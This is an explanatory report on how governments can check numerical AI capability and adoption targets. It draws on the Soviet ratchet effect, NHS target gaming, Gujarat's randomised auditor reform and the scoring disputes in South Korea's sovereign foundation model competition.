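# Measuring AI Progress Against Government Targets for Capability and Deployment

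## Why governments find it hard to check their own AI targets

Many governments now set numerical goals for artificial intelligence (AI). Some goals specify how well a country's own AI models should perform against the best in the world. Others specify what share of firms, citizens or public offices should be using AI by a given year. South Korea, China, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Russia have all adopted goals of one kind or the other. The United States and the United Kingdom publish national AI plans and then report on their own progress.

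A numerical AI target is harder to check than it looks because officials must first decide what counts as reaching it, and then get the figures from people who mostly have a reason to want them high.

### Goals and the indicators that stand for them

A capability target is a government goal for how well AI systems must perform, either in absolute terms or relative to other systems. South Korea set a relative target in June 2025, when its science ministry opened a competition for models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest global models from the previous six months, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. The required performance rises each time a foreign company releases a better model, so a Korean team can improve a great deal and still fall further behind.

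A deployment mandate is a government goal or order for how widely firms, citizens or public agencies must use AI. For example, China's central government (State Council, 2025) called for a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

Nobody can measure "performance" or "penetration" directly, because performance has no unit and penetration could mean several things. Officials therefore choose an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands for the goal, such as a test score or the share of firms that report using AI in a survey. An indicator can rise without any progress toward the goal. For example, a government that wants more productive factories might count how many have bought an AI licence, but a factory that buys a licence and never uses the software still raises the count.

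### Who holds the figures

The state announces the target, but AI companies, ministries, and local governments hold the information needed to check it. AI companies know what went into a model's training and how the model did on internal tests. They also have records of accounts, requests, and tokens, the fragments of text by which they meter their services. Ministries know which of their AI systems are running and which exist only in a contract. Local governments know, or could find out, how many workshops in their district use AI at all.

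Most of these parties gain from a good figure and lose from a bad one. In the Korean competition, each team was to start with 500 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and could get more than 1,000 if its evaluations went well. A ministry's budget for the next year or a local official's promotion may also depend on the figures.

In self-reporting, the party being judged supplies the data. The obvious alternative is an independent evaluator, a body that measures performance and that the measured party neither pays nor controls. But an independent evaluator also needs access to the model, the records or the building, and the company or ministry being measured often decides whether to grant it.

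Governments also have a stake in the results. A minister who has announced a target has reason to prefer a generous indicator, and the officials who would have to report a failure often work for that minister. Even if the government can check the companies, the country may still have no one who can check the government.

Sometimes nobody has the figure needed to check a target. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve research note, reports that about 10 to 11% of businesses answering the main official survey in late 2025 did not know whether they used AI. Early workplace surveys also found employees using AI tools without management's knowledge or approval. Allen noted that because the tools are so general and easy to access, it is hard to tell a few casual experiments from a real change in how a firm works.

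### Scoring a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which testers score AI models. On a benchmark, "95% of the best model" would naturally mean 95% of its score, so the result depends heavily on which test is used. If the best model gets 99 questions out of 100 right, a rival with 94 right has reached about 95% of that score while making six times as many mistakes. On a harder test, the best model might get 40 right and the same rival 20, which would put the rival at 50%.

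Governments seldom rely on one test. A composite index is a weighted sum of several benchmarks or indicators. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that the Korean ministry's August 2026 evaluation gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgment and 25 to user ratings (Dokpamo is the programme's Korean short name). The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in language, and model B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, B wins by 62.5 to 60. If mathematics counts for 70% of the index, A wins by 68 to 61.5.

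Another difficulty is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The model can then reproduce answers from that data and score higher than its ability warrants. Contamination can be accidental, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. Outsiders who cannot inspect the training data will struggle to rule it out. Testers therefore value held-out tests, whose questions they keep secret from developers.

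### A thousand firms

Deployment mandates depend on a different kind of number, the adoption rate, which is the share of a defined group that uses AI. Changing the group can move the rate as much as changing what counts as using AI.

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 firms, 300 have somebody who uses a chatbot at least occasionally. Of those 300, 80 have also built AI into a production process, and 20 of the 80 would have to stop work without it. The other 700 firms use no AI. A statistician could truthfully report an adoption rate of 30%, 8% or 2%, depending on how adoption is defined.

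Now give the firms employees. Let 950 of them have 10 each and the other 50 have 500 each, 34,500 people in all. Large firms tend to take up AI sooner, so let 40 of the 50 large firms use a chatbot and 30 of them have AI in production. The 20 firms that depend on AI are all small software start-ups. Weighting by employees means that each firm counts in proportion to its staff:

| Definition of use | Firms | Share of firms | Employees at those firms | Share weighted by employees |
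|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional chatbot use or more | 300 | 30% | 22,600 | 66% |
| AI in a production process | 80 | 8% | 15,500 | 45% |
| Firm depends on AI | 20 | 2% | 200 | 0.6% |

A government that promised 50% adoption has comfortably met its goal or badly missed it, depending on a choice that few readers of the press release will notice. It could report an even higher rate by leaving out firms with fewer than 50 employees, which would raise the chatbot rate to 40 out of 50, or 80%. All of these figures are correct, but the weighted ones are easy to misread. The 66% figure is the share of employees who work at a firm where somebody uses a chatbot, not the share who use one themselves.

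The firm sizes in the example roughly match those in the US. According to figures Allen compiled, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but only about 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. The published US adoption rates also vary about as much as the invented ones. Allen reported that 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, based on the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives, firms employing 78% of the labour force had adopted it. In a third survey, of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI (which produces text or images) for their jobs.

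Allen thought that differences in firm size and weighting explained a good part of the gap between 18% and 78%. According to a later Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting by employment raises the Bureau's own 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from how the surveyors worded the question and whom they asked, and Allen also raised the possibility that executives feel some pressure to report AI use. The working paper also reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% of firms that reported using it in a business function. Evidently, staff in some firms were using AI before the firm itself had adopted it.

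Rewording a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use by more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", so firms that used AI only in marketing or accounting could now say yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% with the change. A year of growth under the old question had added 3.9 points. In the months after the change, the rate stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

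The American denominator also excludes some businesses. The survey covers only businesses with employees and leaves out farms, according to a description published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A self-employed translator with no employees who works with AI all day therefore doesn't count in either the numerator or the denominator.

### How a number goes wrong

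The US survey is in one respect an easy case, because no business gains or loses by its answer. When a figure has consequences, people begin trying to influence the figure itself. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities (cited in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*).

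Manheim and Garrabrant pointed out that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures. Three kinds of problem with government targets are worth separating, because a solution to one may not solve another.

The simplest problem is false reporting. For example, officials in a district with 20 factories that use AI might report 50. The standard defence is a back-check, in which inspectors repeat the measurement on a random sample of the reports to see whether the answers agree. This works as long as the inspectors can get into the factories and do not answer to the people who wrote the reports.

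People can also work to raise an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. In May 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) described how Amazon employees were reportedly running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their token counts and climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers looked at them anyway. At Meta, a similar leaderboard covering roughly 85,000 workers recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The companies soon scrapped the tracking, Fortune (2026) reported, and an Amazon senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

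A back-check would have found nothing wrong at Amazon, because the employees really had used every token on the leaderboard. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on questions much like those in a benchmark gets a real score, but a buyer can learn little from it about how the model will do on other work. Counting use may still have some value early on. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, argued that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. But the count then serves as an incentive, and a government that also wants to know how much useful work AI is doing needs a second measure, preferably one with no reward attached.

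The last problem is that nobody fixed the definition, which can make a target hard to check even when nobody lies or wastes effort. The State Council's document doesn't state what counts as penetration or what its percentages are a share of, and the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, noted that there was no guidance on how to measure it. If officials choose the definition after the data have come in, they can choose among figures like those in the table above. Inspectors can't help, because they have no fixed definition to check the figures against. Governments can easily prevent this, but only if they publish the definition and the denominator before the counting starts. If either has to change, they can report results under both the old and new versions for a while so that readers can see how much of the movement is real.

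### Four questions for any target

- What counts, and out of what total? An answer needs both the definition of use or performance and the denominator, with the date on which officials fixed them.
- Who does the counting? It matters whether these people gain by a high figure, and whether they observe the thing themselves or add up what others send in.
- Who else can check? An outsider needs the underlying records or the model itself, and also the freedom to publish an unwelcome result.
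- What follows from a miss? If nothing does, few people will bother to falsify the figure, and few will bother to measure it well. If money or careers depend on it, the pressure on the number grows. A hit can have consequences too: where a good result this year raises the target for next year, people may hold back on purpose, which economists call the ratchet effect.

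## What earlier state targets did to the data reported

Governments set numerical targets for factories, hospitals and air quality long before they set any for AI, and researchers have since compared some of the reported figures with more reliable data. Most of those figures made performance look better than it was. Soviet factories could also produce less than they were able to, because a good year brought a harder target.

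### Soviet factories and the ratchet

Every Soviet enterprise had an output plan. Its manager earned a bonus worth 40 to 60% of a month's salary for fulfilling the plan and a larger one for exceeding it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. The planners knew less than the manager about what the factory could produce, so they used last year's output to guide next year's target.

This gave managers two reasons to mislead, as Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model*. Before the planners fixed a target, managers gained by persuading them that the factory could make very little. Afterwards, managers could gain by holding back output in the hope of a smaller quota next time.

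Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the holding back. In its simplest form the model needs only a bonus rule and a rule for updating the target:

- bonus this year = *b* × (output − target)
- next year's target = this year's target + *λ* × (output − target)

Here *b* is the payment per tonne, and *λ* is the share of any surplus that the planners add to the next target. If *λ* is 0, the target never changes, and if it is 1, next year's target is this year's output.

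Suppose *b* is 10 roubles, *λ* is one half and the first target is 100 tonnes. The factory makes 100 tonnes without strain and can reach 120, but each tonne above 100 takes effort the manager values at 6 roubles. The planners deduct the same 10 roubles from the manager's pay for each tonne below target. The manager retires after two years, so has no reason to hold back in the second year.

| | Year 1 output | Year 1 bonus minus effort | Year 2 target | Year 2 output | Year 2 bonus minus effort | Total |
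|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort in both years | 120 | 80 | 110 | 120 | −20 | 60 |
| Holding back in year 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

The manager does better by making 20 tonnes less. An extra tonne in the first year earns 10 roubles but raises the next target by half a tonne, which costs 5 roubles the following year. The remaining 5 roubles are less than the 6 roubles of effort needed to make the tonne. Under these rules, the manager gains by holding back whenever the effort per tonne costs more than *b*(1 − *λ*). If the effort cost only 4 roubles per tonne, the manager would be left with 140 roubles after working at full effort and 120 after holding back.

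A manager who expects to stay for decades has more reason to hold back. The higher target carries over from year to year, so a manager who earns 10 roubles for an extra tonne today loses 5 next year, 2.50 the year after, and so on, until the losses almost cancel the gain. The extra tonne is worth something only because the manager values money now more than money later. At a yearly discount rate *r*, it is worth *b*/(1 + *λ*/*r*) in total, which is 1.67 roubles instead of 10 when *r* is 10%.

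Real Soviet bonuses also included a lump sum for reaching the target, which can make holding back output profitable even for a manager who doesn't mind the extra effort. Suppose the lump sum is 500 roubles, with 10 more for each tonne above target, and the manager knows that an ageing furnace will limit next year's output to 108 tonnes. Making 120 tonnes now earns 700 roubles but raises the next target to 110, which the furnace can't reach, so the manager gets nothing next year. Making 105 tonnes earns 550 roubles now and sets the next target at 102.5, so the manager can earn another 555 next year, for a total of 1,105. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes a remark by the economist Alec Nove that fits this case: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

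In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton analyzed the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that raising future targets after good performance typically pushes output below capacity, but not always. Economists also disagreed about whether planners ratcheted targets up this way at all. David Granick used statistics to argue in 1980 that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* countered with East German data in which planners changed targets after the fact, partly in response to performance.

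Better evidence of the behaviour comes from ordinary companies. Hwang (2018), in *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect*, cites a study in which retail store managers who had sold well for the first three quarters of the year slackened in the last quarter, then easily met the next year's target. Luo, Wang and Li (2016), in *Incentive Mechanism Design Aiming at Deflated Performance Manipulation in Retail Firms*, modelled managers who keep selling but report less than they sold, saving the surplus for a later year.

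Hwang's model suggests that the ratchet effect is strongest where the person setting the target knows least about what is achievable, because they rely most on last year's result. Planners also can't easily remove the effect by promising how they will set later targets. Weitzman's 1980 model assumes that planners commit to an updating rule in advance, but Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that they seldom do. In their model, the planner sees the first year's output and then sets new terms. A productive factory therefore gains by appearing unproductive, and the planner may have to overpay in the first year to learn how productive it is.

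In 1971 the Soviet government tried a better-designed bonus. Planners proposed a tentative target, and the enterprise could choose its own. Suppose that each tonne it promised above the tentative target added 10 roubles to the bonus, each extra tonne it made without promising added 7, and each tonne it promised but didn't deliver took away 13. An enterprise that knows it can make 120 tonnes, against a tentative target of 100, gets 200 roubles if it promises 120, 140 if it promises 100 and still makes 120, and 170 if it promises 130. It earns the most by promising what it knows it can make, at least while it thinks only of the current year. Weitzman admired the design but noted that a very good result could still bring tougher terms in the next five-year plan. There were also scattered reports that enterprises had trouble understanding the scheme and that planners were unsure how strictly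 to apply it.

### Ambulances that arrived just in time

A government can avoid the ratchet by setting one fixed target for everybody. But then those below the target have a reason to reach it by any means, and those above it have no reason to stay there. England's National Health Service (NHS) had both problems in the early 2000s.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the annual ratings, from zero to three stars, that the government published for each NHS trust from 2001. Trusts are the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key ones mattered most. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Much of the data came from the trusts themselves.

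One key target was for ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996 with little effect, and in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. Once it counted towards the star ratings, in 2002–03, even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

An inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, then looked at the recorded times. On a graph of honest response times, the number of arrivals should fall gradually and unevenly after the peak. At some trusts the graph had a spike just below eight minutes and a drop immediately after it. The commission found evidence that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Statisticians call such a cluster at a cut-off "bunching". It is a useful warning sign because anyone with the individual records can look for it afterwards.

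Bunching can come from faster work as well as false reporting. Waiting times in hospital emergency departments also peaked at their four-hour target, though much less sharply. Some of that peak may have come from staff hurrying to meet the target, since a doctor can see a patient who has been waiting for three hours and fifty minutes. An ambulance crew can't do much to arrive at seven minutes and fifty seconds rather than at eight minutes and ten.

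A trust could also meet the ambulance target without altering recorded response times. Trusts disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. They also differed on when to start timing a response. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which improved the average but left rural patients waiting longer.

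Hospitals also gamed their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on how long patients could wait on trolleys by moving the trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. In the most serious case, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, according to a parliamentary committee that Bevan and Hood cite.

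Some waits almost certainly did fall. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004 the share was 5.3%, although more people were coming, and the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, found that patients were more satisfied. Patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed, but their reports also improved. In the 2002–03 survey, 69% said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later it was 77%, against an official figure of 96%. The survey figures are inexact because they rely on memory, but patients, unlike hospitals, had no star rating that depended on the waits they reported.

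The gap between England and the rest of the UK is also hard to explain by cheating alone. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, the share of people on waiting lists for a planned admission who had waited over a year was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales, 22% in Northern Ireland and reportedly almost zero in England. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 English trusts found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three, which seems too little to produce a gap of that size.

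The journalist Nicholas Timmins has "no doubt" that the targets cut waits, according to a summary of the research's influence by LSE, Bevan's university. Bevan and Hood are more cautious. They accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but say that nobody knows how much of the gain was real, or how much worse care became where no target applied. Nobody had systematically audited the data. They suspected that central government might prefer not to check, since ministers wanted the targets met as much as the trusts did. Soviet supervisors had a similar interest and often knowingly overlooked their enterprises' tricks.

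### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Hiring outside auditors may not solve the problem, because an auditor also has a client to please. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to commission a yearly environmental audit and send it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much smoke could expect to lose the work.

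*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, factories no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the audit, at the same factory and often the same chimney. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

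The old system provided almost no useful information. Under it, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. According to the back-checks, the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as the English ambulance times clustered below eight minutes.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from bringing in more honest people.

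The factories also cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a regulator with accurate information. The English targets had put pressure on people who measured their own performance, whereas the Gujarat experiment reduced pollution by changing only the auditors' incentives.

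The treated factories in the trial got random assignment, central payment and back-checks all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A government that adopted only central payment, for example, would not know how much of the effect to expect.

### Taking the readings away from officials

In China, local officials' careers depended partly on air pollution figures, and local staff ran the monitoring stations and reported the results. From about 2012, the central government replaced this system, city by city, with automatic monitors that send their readings directly to the national authorities.

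Cities switched to the new monitors on different days, so Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) could compare reported pollution just before and just after each switch. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* reports 654 such comparisons. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Installing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so if the new readings are right, the old ones were about a quarter too low.

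After the switch improved the figures, online searches for face masks and air filters rose, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate information.

Some of the 35% may reflect less accurate manual methods rather than lying. The distinction matters a lot to a government deciding whether to punish anybody, but little to one that only wants to know how dirty the air is. Automation still leaves some room for cheating, because local people may be able to reach the monitors.

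### Checking growth from space

Sometimes inspectors cannot repeat a measurement and governments will not hand over their instruments, as with national income. A country's own statisticians compile its growth figures, and an authoritarian government can pressure them with little risk that a newspaper or an opposition party will object.

Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP growth with changes in countries' brightness at night, measured by satellite. Richer places tend to use more light, and governments can't alter the satellite images. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which suggests that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. At 35%, a country whose economy actually grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

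The inference depends on light responding to real growth in the same way under both kinds of government. An autocracy's honest figures could look inflated if more of its growth came from activities that give off little light. Martínez tested for many such differences between countries and still found the gap. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, which is expected if they manipulated their figures and harder to explain by the structure of the economy.

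The light data also have problems. *Which night lights data should we use in economics, and where?* (2021), by John Gibson and colleagues, criticised the older satellite images, the kind Martínez used. These images blur light across neighbouring areas, don't show differences between very bright city centres and measure rural light poorly. Random errors would mostly add noise, but errors that differ between rich and poor or urban and rural countries could bias a comparison.

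Even if the method is sound, it describes an average over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government lied about a particular year. Outside data of this kind are better for deciding whose figures to check more closely.

### Which remedies anyone has tested

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence because researchers assigned it at random in a working regulatory system, then measured both the reports and actual emissions. It is also the model for later proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund. The evidence on how automatic monitors affected reporting is nearly as strong, although researchers used the dates of the switch to them in place of random assignment.

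The ratchet effect also has a remedy, competition in the labour market, though it has been tested only in the laboratory. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had people play firms and workers. Workers held back considerably when a firm could respond to high output by demanding more, but almost stopped doing so once there was competition, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This may not help a government much, since a ministry ordered to use AI has no rival employer to go to.

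Most of the other ideas are supported mainly by argument. Bevan and Hood suggested making the details of monitoring unpredictable, so that managers know the goal but not exactly what inspectors will measure or when. They also wanted a body dedicated to auditing performance data, and more visits in person. They supported visits with experience from nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. But they offered no trials of these measures, and claimed only that the measures could plausibly reduce gaming. The theory behind the Soviet bonus of 1971 is neat, but Weitzman similarly said that a verdict would have to wait for results.

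How much of this carries over to AI depends on the kind of target. Deployment mandates are fairly similar to the Gujarat case, because inspectors can visit a sample of the factories said to use AI.

Capability targets are a worse fit. Particulates are measured in milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and two competent engineers with probes in the same chimney should get roughly the same answer. If they don't, one of them has made a mistake or is lying. AI capability has no such physical unit, so two honest evaluators can disagree. A back-check can usefully establish that a company reported its benchmark score correctly, but not that the benchmark measured what the government had promised.

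The ratchet also applies to only some AI targets. South Korea's 95% goal rises when foreign models improve, so a Korean team doesn't make its own next target harder by doing well. But a ministry whose quota of AI systems depends on how many it deployed last year raises its next quota by deploying more, much as a Soviet factory manager did by producing more.

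## South Korea's target of 95% of the best models' performance

South Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project is the clearest test so far of a capability target. The government set a goal of matching 95% of the best recent models' performance, paid companies to compete to reach it and eventually published most of the scores. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses, and "sovereign" means that a Korean team must have designed and trained it.

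The science ministry began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to drop teams about every six months until two were left. According to Kim, each team's allocation rose from 500 Nvidia B200 GPUs to 768 in early 2026, with about 1,000 planned for the second half of the year. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, the ministry estimated that renting 1,000 GPUs for six months would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team.

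The government also spent about $45 million on training data in the first round, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. SemiAnalysis put the whole budget at around $350 million, a tiny fraction of what American laboratories spend.

### Round one and the rule on borrowed parts

LG won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. It got 33.6 of 40 points for benchmarks, 31.6 of 35 from a panel of experts and all 25 from a panel of users, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. More than half of its points came from people's judgments, so the score does not mean that LG reached 90.2% of the best models' performance.

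The benchmark points came from three sets of tests. LG scored 9.2 out of 10 on a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, and 14.4 out of 20 on tests commonly used internationally. LG and Upstage both got the full 10 points on the third set, the "target-specific" tests. LG's weakest result, 72%, was on the international tests, which are the closest of the three sets to the government's stated goal.

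Naver Cloud scored well enough to finish among the top four, but the ministry excluded it because its model failed a separate test of originality. Naver had used a vision encoder, the part of a model that turns images into numbers, from Qwen, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba. It had also used the encoder's weights, the numerical settings learned in training. The ministry allowed open-source designs but required each team to start from newly initialised weights and train them itself.

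To check whether the teams had used weights from elsewhere, ten outside specialists read their technical reports and training logs, which record how a model's errors change during training. Newly initialised weights are usually random, so the errors start high and fall as the model learns. If a component works well from the first step, its weights probably came from somewhere else. The teams supplied the logs themselves, so a team could perhaps have altered them undetected, but Naver's use of outside encoders was already publicly controversial.

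Digital Today quoted two professors who disagreed about the rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought that a model for core national infrastructure must not depend on foreign technology. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that there is no need to insist on building everything from scratch, because the right to modify and run the model independently is what matters. Others pointed out that a team aiming for 95% of the best performance would do better if it could borrow existing technology.

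The rule keeps the target meaningful. Without it, a team could download a strong Chinese model, train it a little further and get much closer to 95%, but the score would be little evidence that Koreans can build such a model themselves. But the ministry's definition was too loose to prevent a dispute. After the round, the vice minister promised more specific criteria for originality and the use of open-source parts, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다"*.

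NC AI was also eliminated because of weak benchmark results, leaving three teams instead of the four the ministry had wanted. Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to compete for the vacant place. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with a team of about 30 that had failed to get into the original five.

### Round two

For the second round, in August 2026, the ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed much of how those points were awarded. The largest change was to base 25 of the benchmark points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from around the world. The ministry commissioned the tests, so the teams, unlike the Gujarat factories, did not choose their own tester.

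The index combines nine benchmarks. In the version used in August, tests of AI agents made up 34% of the score, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24% and general ability 18%, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 싸움은 체급 순이 아니었다… 독파모 성적표 뒤집힌 이유*. None of the tests was in Korean, so NIA's own test, worth 15 points, covered Korean along with subjects such as mathematics and safety.

The ministry at first published only averages and gaps between teams, then named the top scorer in each part. It released the full scores on 27 August, after Motif demanded them and the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures from *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

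| Part (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, raw score | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA test, raw score | 728.7 | 732.4 | 705.8 | 702.8 |
| NIA test (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI start-up heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
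| Citizens (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

Motif was far ahead on the index but last on every other measure. On the index, it scored 3.1 points more than SK Telecom, the winner, but it scored 0.7 fewer on the NIA test, 2.2 fewer from the experts, 3.2 fewer from the start-up heads and 1.8 fewer from the citizens. Overall, it finished 4.8 points behind SK Telecom and 3.2 behind LG, the lowest-ranked team to avoid elimination.

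The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that no single part had been decisive. The scores are consistent with this in a narrow sense, because Motif would still have finished last if the ministry had left out only one of the two user panels. But if it had left out both, LG would have been eliminated instead, with 50.1 points against 51.5 for SK Telecom, 51.7 for Motif and 51.8 for Upstage.

The expert panel could award the most points but didn't separate the teams much. The gap between first and last was only 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 for the users, who could award 10 fewer points. The effect of each part of a composite index on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its official weight.

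Motif also objected to how the ministry converted the index scores. The ministry treated 100 as full marks, although no model in the world had scored above 63. This made each index point worth a quarter of a point in the competition, which reduced Motif's lead over LG from 16.4 points to 4.1. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’*, criticised the use of this design in a project meant to produce a world-class model.

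Other conversions would have been just as easy to defend. The ministry could have given full marks for matching the leading model, or for matching the best Korean one:

| Index score that earns full marks | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the ministry's rule) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| 63 (leading model) | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| 47.4 (best Korean model) | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 |

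Since the project's goal is relative to the leading models, 63 is the most natural choice. Motif would still have lost by 0.8 points under that rule. It would have survived only if the ministry had scored the Korean teams relative to one another.

Upstage had the highest raw total in the NIA results, 732.4, but SK Telecom, with 728.7, got the highest converted score, 13.4 to Upstage's 13.3. The agency probably gave some subjects more weight than others, since multiplying both totals by the same number could not have put SK Telecom ahead. The 0.1-point difference didn't affect who went through. Outsiders need the weights to check the NIA scores, though they can reproduce the conversion of the index and user scores with simple arithmetic.

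### What the user panels measured

The 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public tried each team's model on a website provided by the team, then rated it from 1 to 5. The start-up heads gave Motif an average of 2.80 and SK Telecom 3.86. The members of the public gave Motif an average of 2.85, Upstage 3.65, SK Telecom 3.77 and LG 3.79.

About 1,400 people applied to join the citizen panel. The ministry drew 200 of them at random, with quotas for age and sex, and excluded those with conflicts of interest. It also screened for people who gave one company top or bottom marks as a block vote. These precautions are sensible, but people who volunteer to test AI models probably like AI more than the average citizen.

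The panel was large enough to detect Motif's low rating but not to rank the others precisely. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, the average of 185 ratings has a standard error of about 0.07. LG's 0.02-point lead over SK Telecom could easily be chance, but Motif was 0.8 points behind its nearest rival.

Motif suspected that brand recognition explained some of the gap. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, and users who knew which company had made each model might have favoured the familiar ones. Motif asked the ministry to disclose whether the test had been blind (곽, 2026, *공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모… 과기정통부, 모티프 이의제기에 세부점수 공개*).

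The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand and that users had rated each model separately rather than ranking them. It had also told users to judge the quality of the content, not the design of the website (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif’s Rejection*). None of these measures would stop a familiar name from influencing a rating.

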